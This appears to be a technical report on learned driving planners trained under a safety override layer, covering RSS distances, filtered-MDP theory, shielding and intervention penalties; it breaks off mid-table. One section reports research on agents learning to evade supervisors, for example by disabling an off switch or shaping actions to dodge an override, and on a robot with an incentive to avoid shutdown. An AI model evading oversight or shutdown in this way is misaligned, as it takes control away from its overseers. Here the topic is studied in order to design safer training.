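# How learned driving planners adapt to a safety override layer

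## Learned driving planners and the rules that override them

A planner is the software in an automated vehicle that decides where the vehicle should go over the next few seconds, and how fast. Engineers can write a planner by hand as a set of rules and penalties, or they can train one on recordings of human driving, in simulation, or both, which makes it a learned planner. Training doesn't guarantee how the planner will behave in rare situations, so many designs add an override layer, a separate component that checks each of the planner's decisions against fixed safety rules and replaces any that break them.

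Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) argued in *SafetyNet* that more data improves a learned planner but its behavior remains unpredictable at times, which is still the usual reason for adding a rule-based layer. They put such a layer, as a fallback, behind a planner trained on 300 hours of expert driving and ran the two together on a real car in downtown San Francisco. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in its robotaxis, where a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls this layer AI-based, so it only loosely resembles the fixed formulas in most of the research.

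If the safety layer is on while the planner learns, the vehicle never carries out a reckless proposal, so the proposal doesn't end in a crash. The planner may learn to depend on the correction, settle just inside the layer's limit, or keep well away from it. The outcome plausibly depends on how engineers connect the two components and what the training rewards.

In this report, the proposed action is the planner's output, and the executed action is what the vehicle does. An intervention is any moment when the two differ because a rule, an expert or a human overrode the planner. The safety envelope is the set of states and actions that count as safe under the fixed rule.

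### What a planner outputs and how engineers train it

Many planners output a trajectory, a list of points for the vehicle to pass through over the next few seconds. Others output controls (throttle, brake and steering). *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces planners from early networks that turned camera pixels directly into controls, through trajectory generators, to vision-language-action models, which add language reasoning to the driving network. An override can act on either controls or trajectories. Correcting a single acceleration value is simple, but a layer that overrides trajectories has to check a whole path against everything else that is moving.

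Researchers usually model driving as a Markov decision process, and *Sequence of Expert* (2025) gives a standard version. The state *s* covers the vehicle and the road users around it. The action *a* is a planned trajectory or a control command. Transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is, and a reward *r(s, a)* scores safety, progress and comfort in a single number. A learned planner is a policy π, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

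The return, which is what matters over a whole drive, is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The state value function *v*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* if the vehicle follows the policy from there. The action value function *q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the vehicle takes action *a* in *s* and follows the policy afterwards. A car traveling at 20 m/s ten meters behind a slow truck is in a low-value state, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

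Imitation learning makes no use of the reward. Engineers collect pairs of observations *o* and expert responses *y*, and adjust the network's weights θ to make its outputs match:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of recorded pairs, and the loss 𝓛 measures the gap between what the expert did and what the network would do. *DriveMLP* (2026) attributes this method's dominance to how well it scales with large collections of human driving. But when the network drives, its errors accumulate. A small drift from the lane center produces an observation slightly unlike the recordings, which makes the next output slightly worse. Yang and colleagues note that human recordings contain few recoveries from such drift. The network can also learn shortcuts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026)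 lists planners that copy the expert's previous action.

Reinforcement learning uses the reward directly. The policy drives, normally in simulation, and the algorithm shifts it toward actions that led to higher returns. Most modern versions train two networks together: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. The critic's estimates guide which actions the actor learns to prefer. On-policy algorithms update the actor only from actions the current policy chose, while off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions chosen in other ways. This difference is important when an override replaces the policy's action with another.

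Many planners first learn basic driving skills by imitation. Reinforcement learning or another form of post-training then refines them, with rewards for behavior such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. Some developers also train the planner directly on logs of human takeovers.

### How an override layer handles a proposal

At each time step, the layer checks whether the proposed action is safe in the current state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a strict check, which computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach after the action, then tests whether each state in the set is safe and leaves at least one safe action to follow. The second condition rules out actions that are harmless now but lead to a position from which no maneuver can prevent a crash. As long as its model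 of traffic covers what real traffic does, the check never passes an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one.

If the proposal passes, the vehicle executes it unchanged. If it fails, designers have two main options. One is a fixed fallback, typically an emergency stop, which the layer executes whatever the planner had proposed. The other is projection, in which the layer looks for the safe action nearest to the proposal:

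$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert \hat a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being safe in state } s$$

Suppose the rules currently require braking of at least 2 m/s², and the fallback is a full stop at 8 m/s². If a planner proposes to brake at 1.9 m/s², projection changes its command by 0.1 m/s², which a passenger would not notice, while the fallback changes it by 6.1 m/s². If the planner instead proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², projection changes the command by 3 m/s² and the fallback changes it by 9 m/s². A fixed fallback therefore makes a large correction even when the error is small, whereas projection changes the command only as much as the rules require.

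*Mosaic* (2026), a framework that combines a learned planner with a rule-based one, falls back on an emergency stop only when the trajectories of both planners fail verification. The stop originally braked at 4.05 m/s², the comfort threshold of the nuPlan driving benchmark. Mosaic's developers made the braking stronger because they considered comfort a poor standard for a last resort.

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a safety layer that works on two numbers, a combined throttle-and-brake command and a steering command. Five rules each limit one of these numbers. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The layer then uses projection to find the command closest to the planner's that respects all the limits. Where several rules limit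 the same number, the strictest limit applies.

It is unclear which option helps a planner learn better. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe actions outright did best on average across five reinforcement learning algorithms, but they tested on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, which have little in common with traffic. They also describe action masking, in which the policy can choose only from safe actions, so no intervention takes place.

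### The RSS safe distance

Any safety override layer needs a definition of "safe". The best-known one for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns five common-sense rules into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Most of the work on overrides draws on the rule against hitting the car in front.

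The formula rests on a worst case. The leading car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The following car takes some time to react and may even be accelerating in the meantime, and then it brakes at a rate that it can guarantee. The gap is safe if the two cars still do not touch when both have stopped. Checking the end of the maneuver is enough, because the follower has the weaker brakes in this story: once the two speeds are equal, the leader is the slower car from then on and the gap only shrinks. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the very start or at the final standstill. The minimum safe distance, from the follower's front to the leader's rear, is

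$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \,\right]_+$$

where the brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | speed of the following (rear) car | 20 m/s |
| $v_f$ | speed of the leading (front) car | 20 m/s |
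| $\rho$ | reaction time of the follower | 0.5 s |
| $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ | hardest acceleration of the follower during the reaction time | 3 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | braking that the follower guarantees afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | hardest braking to expect of the leader | 8 m/s² |

With these values, the follower covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during its reaction time, plus ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.375 m from accelerating. It is then moving at 21.5 m/s and needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.78 m to stop. The leader needs 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 10 + 0.375 + 57.78 − 25 ≈ 43.2 m, or a little over two seconds of driving at 20 m/s. Most of that distance comes from assuming that the leader can brake twice as hard as the follower will.

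When the gap falls below this distance, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a proper response. During the reaction time, the follower may do anything except exceed its maximum acceleration. After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reached the same result for the longitudinal rule with a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, so there is little doubt about the mathematics. The proof assumes that the leader never reverses or brakes harder than the formula allows for, and the safe distance changes considerably with the parameter values.

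Systems that cite RSS do not always use this formula. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, for example, leave the acceleration during the reaction time out of their obstacle rule. With the base-case numbers, and an actuation delay of 0.5 s in place of the reaction time, their version gives 35 m, about 8 m less than the original. The limits on the planner may therefore be quite different in two papers that both report an "RSS-style" layer.

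RSS also sets only a minimum gap, so gaps of 44 m and 80 m are equally acceptable under the rule. If the training reward favors progress, the planner may learn to keep the 44 m gap.

### Connecting the override to training

The simplest arrangement is to add the override after training. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues froze the weights of a trained planner, TransFuser v6, and attached their override layer. On unfamiliar versions of rare hazards in the Fail2Drive simulation benchmark, the share of routes completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. However, the layer also slowed the car, and minimum-speed infractions rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. On familiar scenes, where the planner already drove well, clean completions slipped from 93.3% to 92.3%. The figures without the layer come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not from a new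 run under the same setup, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Because the weights never changed, none of the difference can be due to the planner adapting, so studies that do train the planner under an override need a baseline of this kind.

Alternatively, the override can be active during training as part of the environment. The learning algorithm then treats the layer as if it were a feature of the road. Write φ(*s*, *a*) for the action that the vehicle executes when the planner proposes *a*. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the resulting training environment by

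$$P_\phi(s' \mid s, a) = P\big(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big)$$

where *P* gives the probability of the next state *s′*. Both what happens next and the reward follow from the executed action. If the planner proposes to accelerate toward a stationary car and the layer brakes, the training record can read "accelerated, slowed down, no crash". Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe the result as "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment".

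When the safety layer overrides a learned planner, engineers can choose which action to record for training. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish training on the action the planner proposed from training on the action the vehicle executed. Recording the proposed action keeps the data consistent with the current policy, as on-policy algorithms require. Recording the executed action links the result to the maneuver that produced it, but the policy did not choose that action, so this option suits off-policy methods better. Engineers can also record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervenes, or train on both this penalized record and the executed-action record.

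A third arrangement builds the override into the policy. The projection becomes the last layer of the network, and the training signal passes back through it to the weights, giving the algorithm direct information about how changing the proposal would change the executed action. This requires extra computation. Whether it sits in the environment or in the policy, projection also causes action aliasing, in which many different unsafe proposals become the same safe action and are indistinguishable in training. In the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, unless they added a remedy for it.

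Some rules in learned planners do not override the planner's decisions. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) cites VAD, a planner whose constraints are terms in the training loss and are not enforced on the road. Such terms may improve the planner, but there is no override layer for it to rely on.

With any of these arrangements, engineers must also decide whether to keep the override on after training. Oh and colleagues prove that training inside a filtered environment need not reduce performance in the long run if the planner keeps using the same filter. Their result does not cover the planner's raw proposals, which can be tested by removing the layer so that every proposal is carried out.

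### The behaviors at issue

Reliance is planner behavior that is acceptable only because the override layer corrects it. For example, a planner might hold 20 m/s behind a slowing car and leave all the braking to the layer. It would have no collisions while the layer was on, but would crash if the layer were turned off. Frequent interventions suggest reliance but don't prove it, since a cautious check also rejects proposals that would have ended safely.

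A planner can drive at the boundary without relying on the layer, as long as all its proposals stay inside the envelope. In the base case it would keep a gap of 43.3 m, because a larger gap would reduce its progress and a smaller one would trigger the brakes. But this leaves no room for a sensor error, or for a leader that brakes harder than 8 m/s². The override can itself push training toward the boundary. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection sends every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the vehicle tries actions on the edge far more often than those in the interior.

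Abrupt interventions are large jumps between the proposed and the executed action, and they depend as much on the design of the layer as on the planner. They can also repeat. Oh and colleagues cite control studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and caused an oscillation known as chattering. In the RSS example, this could happen if the planner lets the gap shrink to 43.0 m and the layer brakes at 4 m/s². Slowing by 0.1 m/s reduces the required distance by about 0.6 m, so the layer releases the brakes almost at once, the planner speeds up again, and the cycle repeats.

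Finally, a planner may learn to avoid interventions. The obvious way to encourage this is to penalize each one, and in the pendulum and quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, a penalty also improved training performance. On the road, a planner could avoid interventions by braking earlier and leaving longer gaps, but it could also do so by hardly moving, since a parked vehicle seldom triggers a rule about following distance. The planner that stays at 43.3 m triggers no interventions either, so the gaps themselves must be measured to distinguish a planner that stays clear of the limit from one that drives along it.

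## Theory of learning from overridden actions

What a planner learns under an override layer depends on how its learning algorithm treats the corrected actions. Suppose a car is closing in on a slower one, and its planner makes two decisions, one while the gap is still long and one just before the gap reaches the safety limit. Braking at the first decision earns a return of 8. Holding speed at the first decision saves a few seconds and earns 10, as long as the car brakes at the second. If the planner proposes to hold speed again, the override layer brakes instead, and the return is still 10 because the car moves exactly as it would if the planner had chosen to brake. Without the layer, the car would crash and incur a penalty of 100.

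| First proposal | Second proposal | Return with the override | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | none needed | 8 | 8 |
| hold speed | brake | 10 | 10 |
| hold speed | hold speed | 10 | −100 |

With the layer on, the last two rows are worth the same, although only the last one is reliance.

### The Modified-Action MDP

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their Modified-Action MDP keeps all the usual parts and adds a function

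$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which is the probability that the agent executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is just π(*a* | *s*). With an override layer φ and a finite set of actions, it is the total probability of all the proposals that the layer turns into *a*:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \sum_{a' :\ \phi(s,a') = a} \pi(a' \mid s)$$

Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting behavior the empirical policy. These correspond to a planner's proposed and executed actions. Their definition is broader than driving requires because 𝒫_A may depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects a network before letting it act, or a robot whose damaged motors no longer follow commands.

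The goal of reinforcement learning can be written in several ways, all of which lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP. Langlois and Everitt showed that they can lead to different policies when the executed action may differ from the proposed one.

### What each algorithm learns

The most direct goal is to find the policy with the highest total return. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and favoring those that score better. They use only returns, not single actions, and the returns already include the override's effects. They therefore find the best policy for the environment with the override in place. For the car, that means either of the two rows with a return of 10, which are equally good by this measure.

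Q-learning instead estimates a value for each action in each state. Its objective is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where *a* is an action that the agent executed and *s′* is the state that followed. 𝒫_A appears nowhere in this equation. The maximum assumes that the agent will execute the best action in the next state, whatever the override would do there. The solution is the same as for an MDP with no override at all, so the policy acts as though the vehicle carried out every proposal.

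For the car, holding speed at the second decision has a value of −100, so the planner brakes by itself. But it still holds speed at the first decision, because braking at the last safe moment earns 10. A planner can thus ignore the override completely and still drive right up to the limit, without relying on the layer to brake.

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that comes next. Under an override this has two possible meanings, and Langlois and Everitt treat them as two algorithms:

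$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \begin{cases} \pi(\cdot \mid s') & \text{Virtual Sarsa} \\ \mathcal{P}_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s') & \text{Empirical Sarsa} \end{cases}$$

Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy and ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent executed, so its values include the effect of later overrides, but it still picks the current action as if that action could not be overridden. This combination can be inconsistent, and Langlois and Everitt construct a small environment in which no policy satisfies Empirical Sarsa's objective.

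The two versions of Sarsa agree on the car above, but disagree if the layer is cruder. Suppose it makes an emergency stop nearly every time the car reaches the second decision, even if the planner already proposes to brake, and the stop earns only 5. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still value late braking at 10, so they hold speed and usually earn 5 from the emergency stop. Empirical Sarsa learns that holding speed earns about 5, less than the 8 for braking early, so it brakes early.

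| Learning objective | Next action in the update | Overrides it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | none, only total returns | all |
| Q-learning | the one with the highest value | none |
| Virtual Sarsa | drawn from the policy | none |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one executed | later ones, but not the current one |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but learns the same thing as off-policy Q-learning. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, which earlier experimenters used to explain such differences, therefore can't fully explain them.

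Langlois and Everitt were mainly worried about agents that learn to get around their supervisors. They distinguish two incentives, both of which they call adversarial. The first is to reach states where the override constrains the agent less, for example by disabling an off switch. The second is to adjust the current proposal so that it doesn't trigger the override. Reward maximization permits both incentives, Empirical Sarsa permits only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa permit neither.

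In driving, a planner that seeks states where the layer has little to do might simply keep a longer gap, which most engineers want, so "adversarial" is often the wrong word for it. Choosing Q-learning to stop a planner from evading the layer would also stop it from learning to keep its distance from the layer's interventions. The planner would also lose return. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the Modified-Action MDP as a causal graph, notes that ignoring knowledge of the override is in general suboptimal, as with the car that keeps running into emergency stops.

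The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. In small simulated environments, including one with simulated oversight, the trained agents behaved as predicted. Driving planners are neural networks, which generalize between states, so the theorems are better treated as a guide to the direction in which each kind of update pushes a planner's behavior than as guarantees.

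### Interruptions, and the need to try every action

The result for Q-learning generalizes an older one from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, it has a reason to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outside work more important.

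They modeled an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions using the probability *I*(*s*) that an interruption is called for in state *s*, the policy π^INT that takes over, and an upper limit θ_t on the probability of interrupting at time *t*. They call a learning policy safely interruptible if it eventually chooses the actions that would be optimal if there were no further interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update draws the next action from the agent's own policy, a rule Langlois and Everitt later called Virtual Sarsa.

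Safe interruptibility is a sensible aim when the supervisor will eventually leave. It is less clearly right for a permanent override layer, because the planner would drive better if it learned to account for the layer's interventions.

The formula includes the limit θ_t so that the agent can keep exploring. Q-learning converges to the right values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and an override that always steps in makes some of those trials impossible. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep the interruption probability below one and let it approach one slowly, for example as 1 − *c′*/log *t*, while the rate of random exploration falls as *c*/log *t*. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which applies the idea to several agents learning together, also makes Q-learning's safety conditional on exploration.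 For a driving planner, the layer has to let some dangerous proposals through during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that sometimes picks random actions, the standard way to ensure exploration in an MDP, may still fail to explore when something else decides which actions it executes.

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) examines when a restriction does this kind of damage. On a 4 × 4 grid, a rule against two right moves in a row causes no damage, because an agent can reach each square by a different route and move right from there. A rule that permits a right move only after two upward moves prevents the agent from ever moving right in the lower two rows. Static rules, which forbid the same action in the same state on every visit, can therefore leave the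 agent with a suboptimal policy. A layer that checks only the current state and proposed action is static.

With a safety layer, losing information about the forbidden actions is probably a bigger problem than losing performance, since the best safe policy would avoid crashes anyway. In the car example with the original layer, if Q-learning records the executed action, it never updates the value of holding speed at the second decision, because the car never holds speed there. If that value started at 0, the planner prefers braking, which is worth 10, and appears perfectly safe. If it started at 50, the planner never stops proposing to hold speed. A neural network estimates the value by generalizing from similar states, and in most of those, with slightly longer gaps, holding speed went well.

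### Recording the proposed or the executed action

Langlois and Everitt's results for Q-learning and Sarsa hold when the training record contains the executed action. If it contains the proposed action instead, the override becomes part of the transitions, so even Q-learning accounts for it.

One example is a grid world in which an agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves become random. Q-learning trained on the moves the agent actually made drinks the whisky, because it values every state as if its future moves will succeed. If it were trained on the intended moves instead, it would learn that moves go wrong after drinking and would avoid the whisky. Training on intended moves is possible only if the override depends only on what the policy does in the current state. A rule-based driving layer meets that condition,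 but a supervisor who inspects the whole network does not.

For the car, the record determines what Q-learning finds out about the second decision:

| What the record contains | Value of braking | Value of holding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 10 | 10 |
| Executed action, layer sometimes lets proposals through | 10 | −100 |
| Executed action, layer always steps in | 10 | never updated |

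The first row shows the simplest form of action aliasing, in which the safety layer maps different proposed actions to the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues proved that when the layer uses projection, a correct critic gives these proposals the same value, so the actor gets no signal to move back toward the safe set.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor. After 50 updates, the policy's action was still unsafe, and projecting it would not have given the best safe action either. An inaccurate critic can help here, because its errors may give the flat region a slope. They also proved that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy, so aliasing affects how learning reaches the optimum but does not change it.

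### The filtered-MDP theorem

Recording the proposed action also removes the exploration problem, because the planner can propose anything at all without danger. Oh and colleagues built their theorem on this arrangement. They start from a set of failure states that the agent must never enter, and take Ω\* to be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state that could follow it is still in Ω\*. A perfect filter φ then satisfies two conditions for every state *s* in Ω\*:

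$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The override layer always returns a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. It can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, so an emergency stop and a projection can both qualify.

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that the rewards, the transition probabilities and the filter don't change over time. Under these assumptions it makes three claims. The vehicle stays in Ω\* throughout training, whatever the planner proposes. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs of this kind also converges on the filtered one, provided that its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes hold there too. Finally, if a policy comes within ε of the best return in the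 filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy could achieve:

$$V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}(s) \ \geq\ V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

The core of the proof is short. When the planner searches over all proposals and the filter replaces the unsafe ones, the set of actions that can come out is exactly the set of safe actions. Maximizing over all proposals is therefore the same as maximizing over safe actions:

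$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\}$$

On the left, *s′* follows from the filtered action, and on the right it follows from *a* itself. The published version uses suprema to cover cases where no best action exists. The two problems have the same optimal values.

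Oh and colleagues tested this in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They used its Car agent, a small robot with two driven wheels. One task was to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall, and the other was to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a wall. They trained each method with five random seeds and compared two filters. The value-based filter used a learned estimate of whether the current state was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated robot reached a safe state such as a standstill.

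The rollout-based filter prevented all violations in both tasks. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered baselines. Final returns with the filters matched or beat those of the baselines. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter also sped up learning, probably because it prevented many useless crashes into the wall.

These results support the theorem, but the tasks made its assumptions easy to meet. The obstacles never moved, stopping was always safe, and the filter could look ahead in a simulator. In traffic, even assuming that Ω\* contains any states is a strong assumption, because no position on a road is safe forever if other drivers might do anything. RSS avoids this problem only by making assumptions about how others behave.

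The theorem puts no condition on the raw proposals, so in the invented example a planner that proposes holding speed twice and one that brakes on its own at the second decision are both optimal. Both earn the same return, so an optimal planner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, which does no harm as long as a perfect filter stays on.

### When the filter is imperfect, too strict or removed

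An imperfect filter sometimes misses. If it fails to brake in a fraction *m* of approaches, a planner that leaves the braking to it earns on average

$$10\,(1-m) - 100\,m = 10 - 110\,m$$

Leaving the braking to the layer earns less than the 8 points for early braking once *m* exceeds about 1.8%, or one miss in 55. If the filter failed that often during training, the planner would learn to brake early. A more reliable filter gives a weaker training signal. With one miss in a thousand, leaving the braking to the layer earns 9.89, against 10 for a planner that brakes by itself at the last moment, and the planner could easily fail to learn from a difference of 0.11 because training is noisy. A planner that relied on the layer would still crash on the road once in every thousand approaches. The problem is worse if the filter is perfect in the simulator and misses only on the road, where sensors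 fail, because the planner never experiences a miss in training.

A filter can also be too strict and block safe actions. This violates the second condition for a perfect filter, so the maximum in the proof is taken over a smaller set of actions. The planner can still learn the best policy within that set, but its return will be equal to or lower than the best return under a perfect filter.

RSS is strict with the base-case values, which assume that the following car brakes at 4 m/s². If the car could brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would fall from 43.2 m to about 14 m, so the layer steps in at many gaps from which the car could still have stopped. Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, which is good advice for performance, but a strict filter can also discourage the planner from relying on it. If a stricter layer braked so early that holding speed earned only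 7, the planner would earn more by braking early itself. A planner that ignores a strict filter also risks chattering.

Removing the filter does the most damage to a planner that has come to rely on it. In the example, the return drops from 10 to −100. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) found that suddenly switching off a shield, their term for an override layer, reveals that the agent relies on it too much. They propose fading the shield out by having it act with a probability that shrinks over time, so that more unsafe proposals go through and bring negative rewards. Orseau and Armstrong's schedule does the reverse, making interruptions more certain over time, but both methods rely on letting the agent see what happens when nobody steps in. Carr and colleagues suggest fading for overly conservative shields, which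 block states that are unfortunate but not critical. In driving, that again suggests doing the fading in a simulator.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) directly compares agents trained with and without a shield in a two-player game of Snake. The rewards encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, with 100 points for winning and −100 for losing. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off. With the shield on, all the agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield did better than every agent trained with one. Snake is very different from traffic, but the filtered-MDP theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, since the return with the filter on reveals little about the planner alone.

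### Charging for interventions

Developers can discourage reliance on the override layer by subtracting a takeover penalty, *p*, from the planner's reward each time the layer intervenes. Suppose the planner can't judge the last safe moment well enough to brake then by itself. It can brake early for a reward of 8 or leave the braking to the layer for a reward of 10 − *p*. It does better by leaving the braking to the layer when *p* is below 2, and by braking early when *p* is above 2. This threshold equals the extra reward the planner would get from waiting if there were no penalty.

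A planner with better timing has the third option of braking by itself at the last moment, which still earns 10 and doesn't trigger the layer. Any penalty above zero makes this better than relying on the layer, but no penalty, however large, makes early braking better than last-moment braking. The penalty therefore stops the planner from relying on the layer, but the car still brakes at the limit. If the planner brakes slightly too late in one approach out of ten and the layer has to step in, last-moment braking earns an average of 10 − 0.1*p*, and early braking is better once *p* exceeds 20. Whether a penalty produces a margin therefore depends on both its size and how uncertain the planner's timing is.

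Many designers scale the penalty with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues describe a common form:

$$h = w\,\lVert a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\text{exec}} \rVert^2$$

Here *w* is a weight that the designer chooses, and the penalty is zero if the proposal was safe. The penalty restores a slope to the flat critic, because proposals farther from the safe set now score worse. The slope is steep for reckless proposals but very shallow for those just over the limit. If the rules require braking at 2 m/s², a proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² incurs a penalty of 9*w*, while a proposal to brake at 1.9 m/s² incurs only 0.01*w*. Markgraf and colleagues also point out that any such penalty changes the optimization goal, so the planner may give up some return to avoid corrections that would have done no harm.

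A penalty for blocked actions can also fail to make an agent safe without its shield, as the Snake agents show. Some of them lost 100 points for every action that the shield blocked, as much as for losing a game, and with the shield off they still played less safely than the agent trained without one. A plausible reason is that a shield keeps the agent out of dangerous positions altogether. The penalty can teach the agent to avoid actions that lead into those positions, but the agent gets no practice at escaping from them. A driving planner that has never followed another car at 15 m would have the same problem if someone switched off its override.

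## Theory of optimization against a fixed constraint

In the braking example, a takeover penalty stopped a planner with good timing from relying on the override layer, but the planner still braked at the limit. Constrained optimization theory explains when a planner will settle at a limit and how strong an opposing incentive must be to move it away.

### Active constraints and the price of a margin

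A constrained optimization problem is to minimize a cost *f*₀(*x*) over all *x* that satisfy *f*₁(*x*) ≤ 0. The constraint is active if *f*₁(*x*) = 0 at the best *x*, and inactive if *f*₁(*x*) < 0 there, which leaves some slack. For a car following another, *x* could be the gap between them, *f*₀ the penalty used in training, and *f*₁(*x*) ≤ 0 the condition for staying within the safety envelope.

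Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, set out the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which link the best choice to a number λ called the multiplier:

$$f_1(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda f_1(x) = 0, \qquad \nabla f_0(x) + \lambda \nabla f_1(x) = 0$$

Because the product λ*f*₁(*x*) is zero, the multiplier can be positive only if the constraint has no slack. When it is positive, the gradient equation implies that the cost would keep falling if *x* could cross the limit, and λ measures how fast. In a convex problem, where the cost has a single bowl shape, any choice that meets all four conditions is the best one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so for a real planner the conditions are only a guide to what a good solution looks like locally.

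Take an invented case. A planner follows a car at 20 m/s, and its training cost depends on the gap *g* in meters:

$$\min_g \; c\,g + \frac{k}{g} \quad \text{subject to } g \ge 43.2$$

The term *cg* penalizes the planner for falling behind, and *k*/*g* penalizes it for being close. The limit of 43.2 m is the RSS safe distance in the base case, and *c* is 1. Without the limit, the total penalty would be lowest at a gap *g* of √(*k*/*c*).

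| *k* | Best gap without the envelope | Best gap with it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30 m | 43.2 m | 0.52 |
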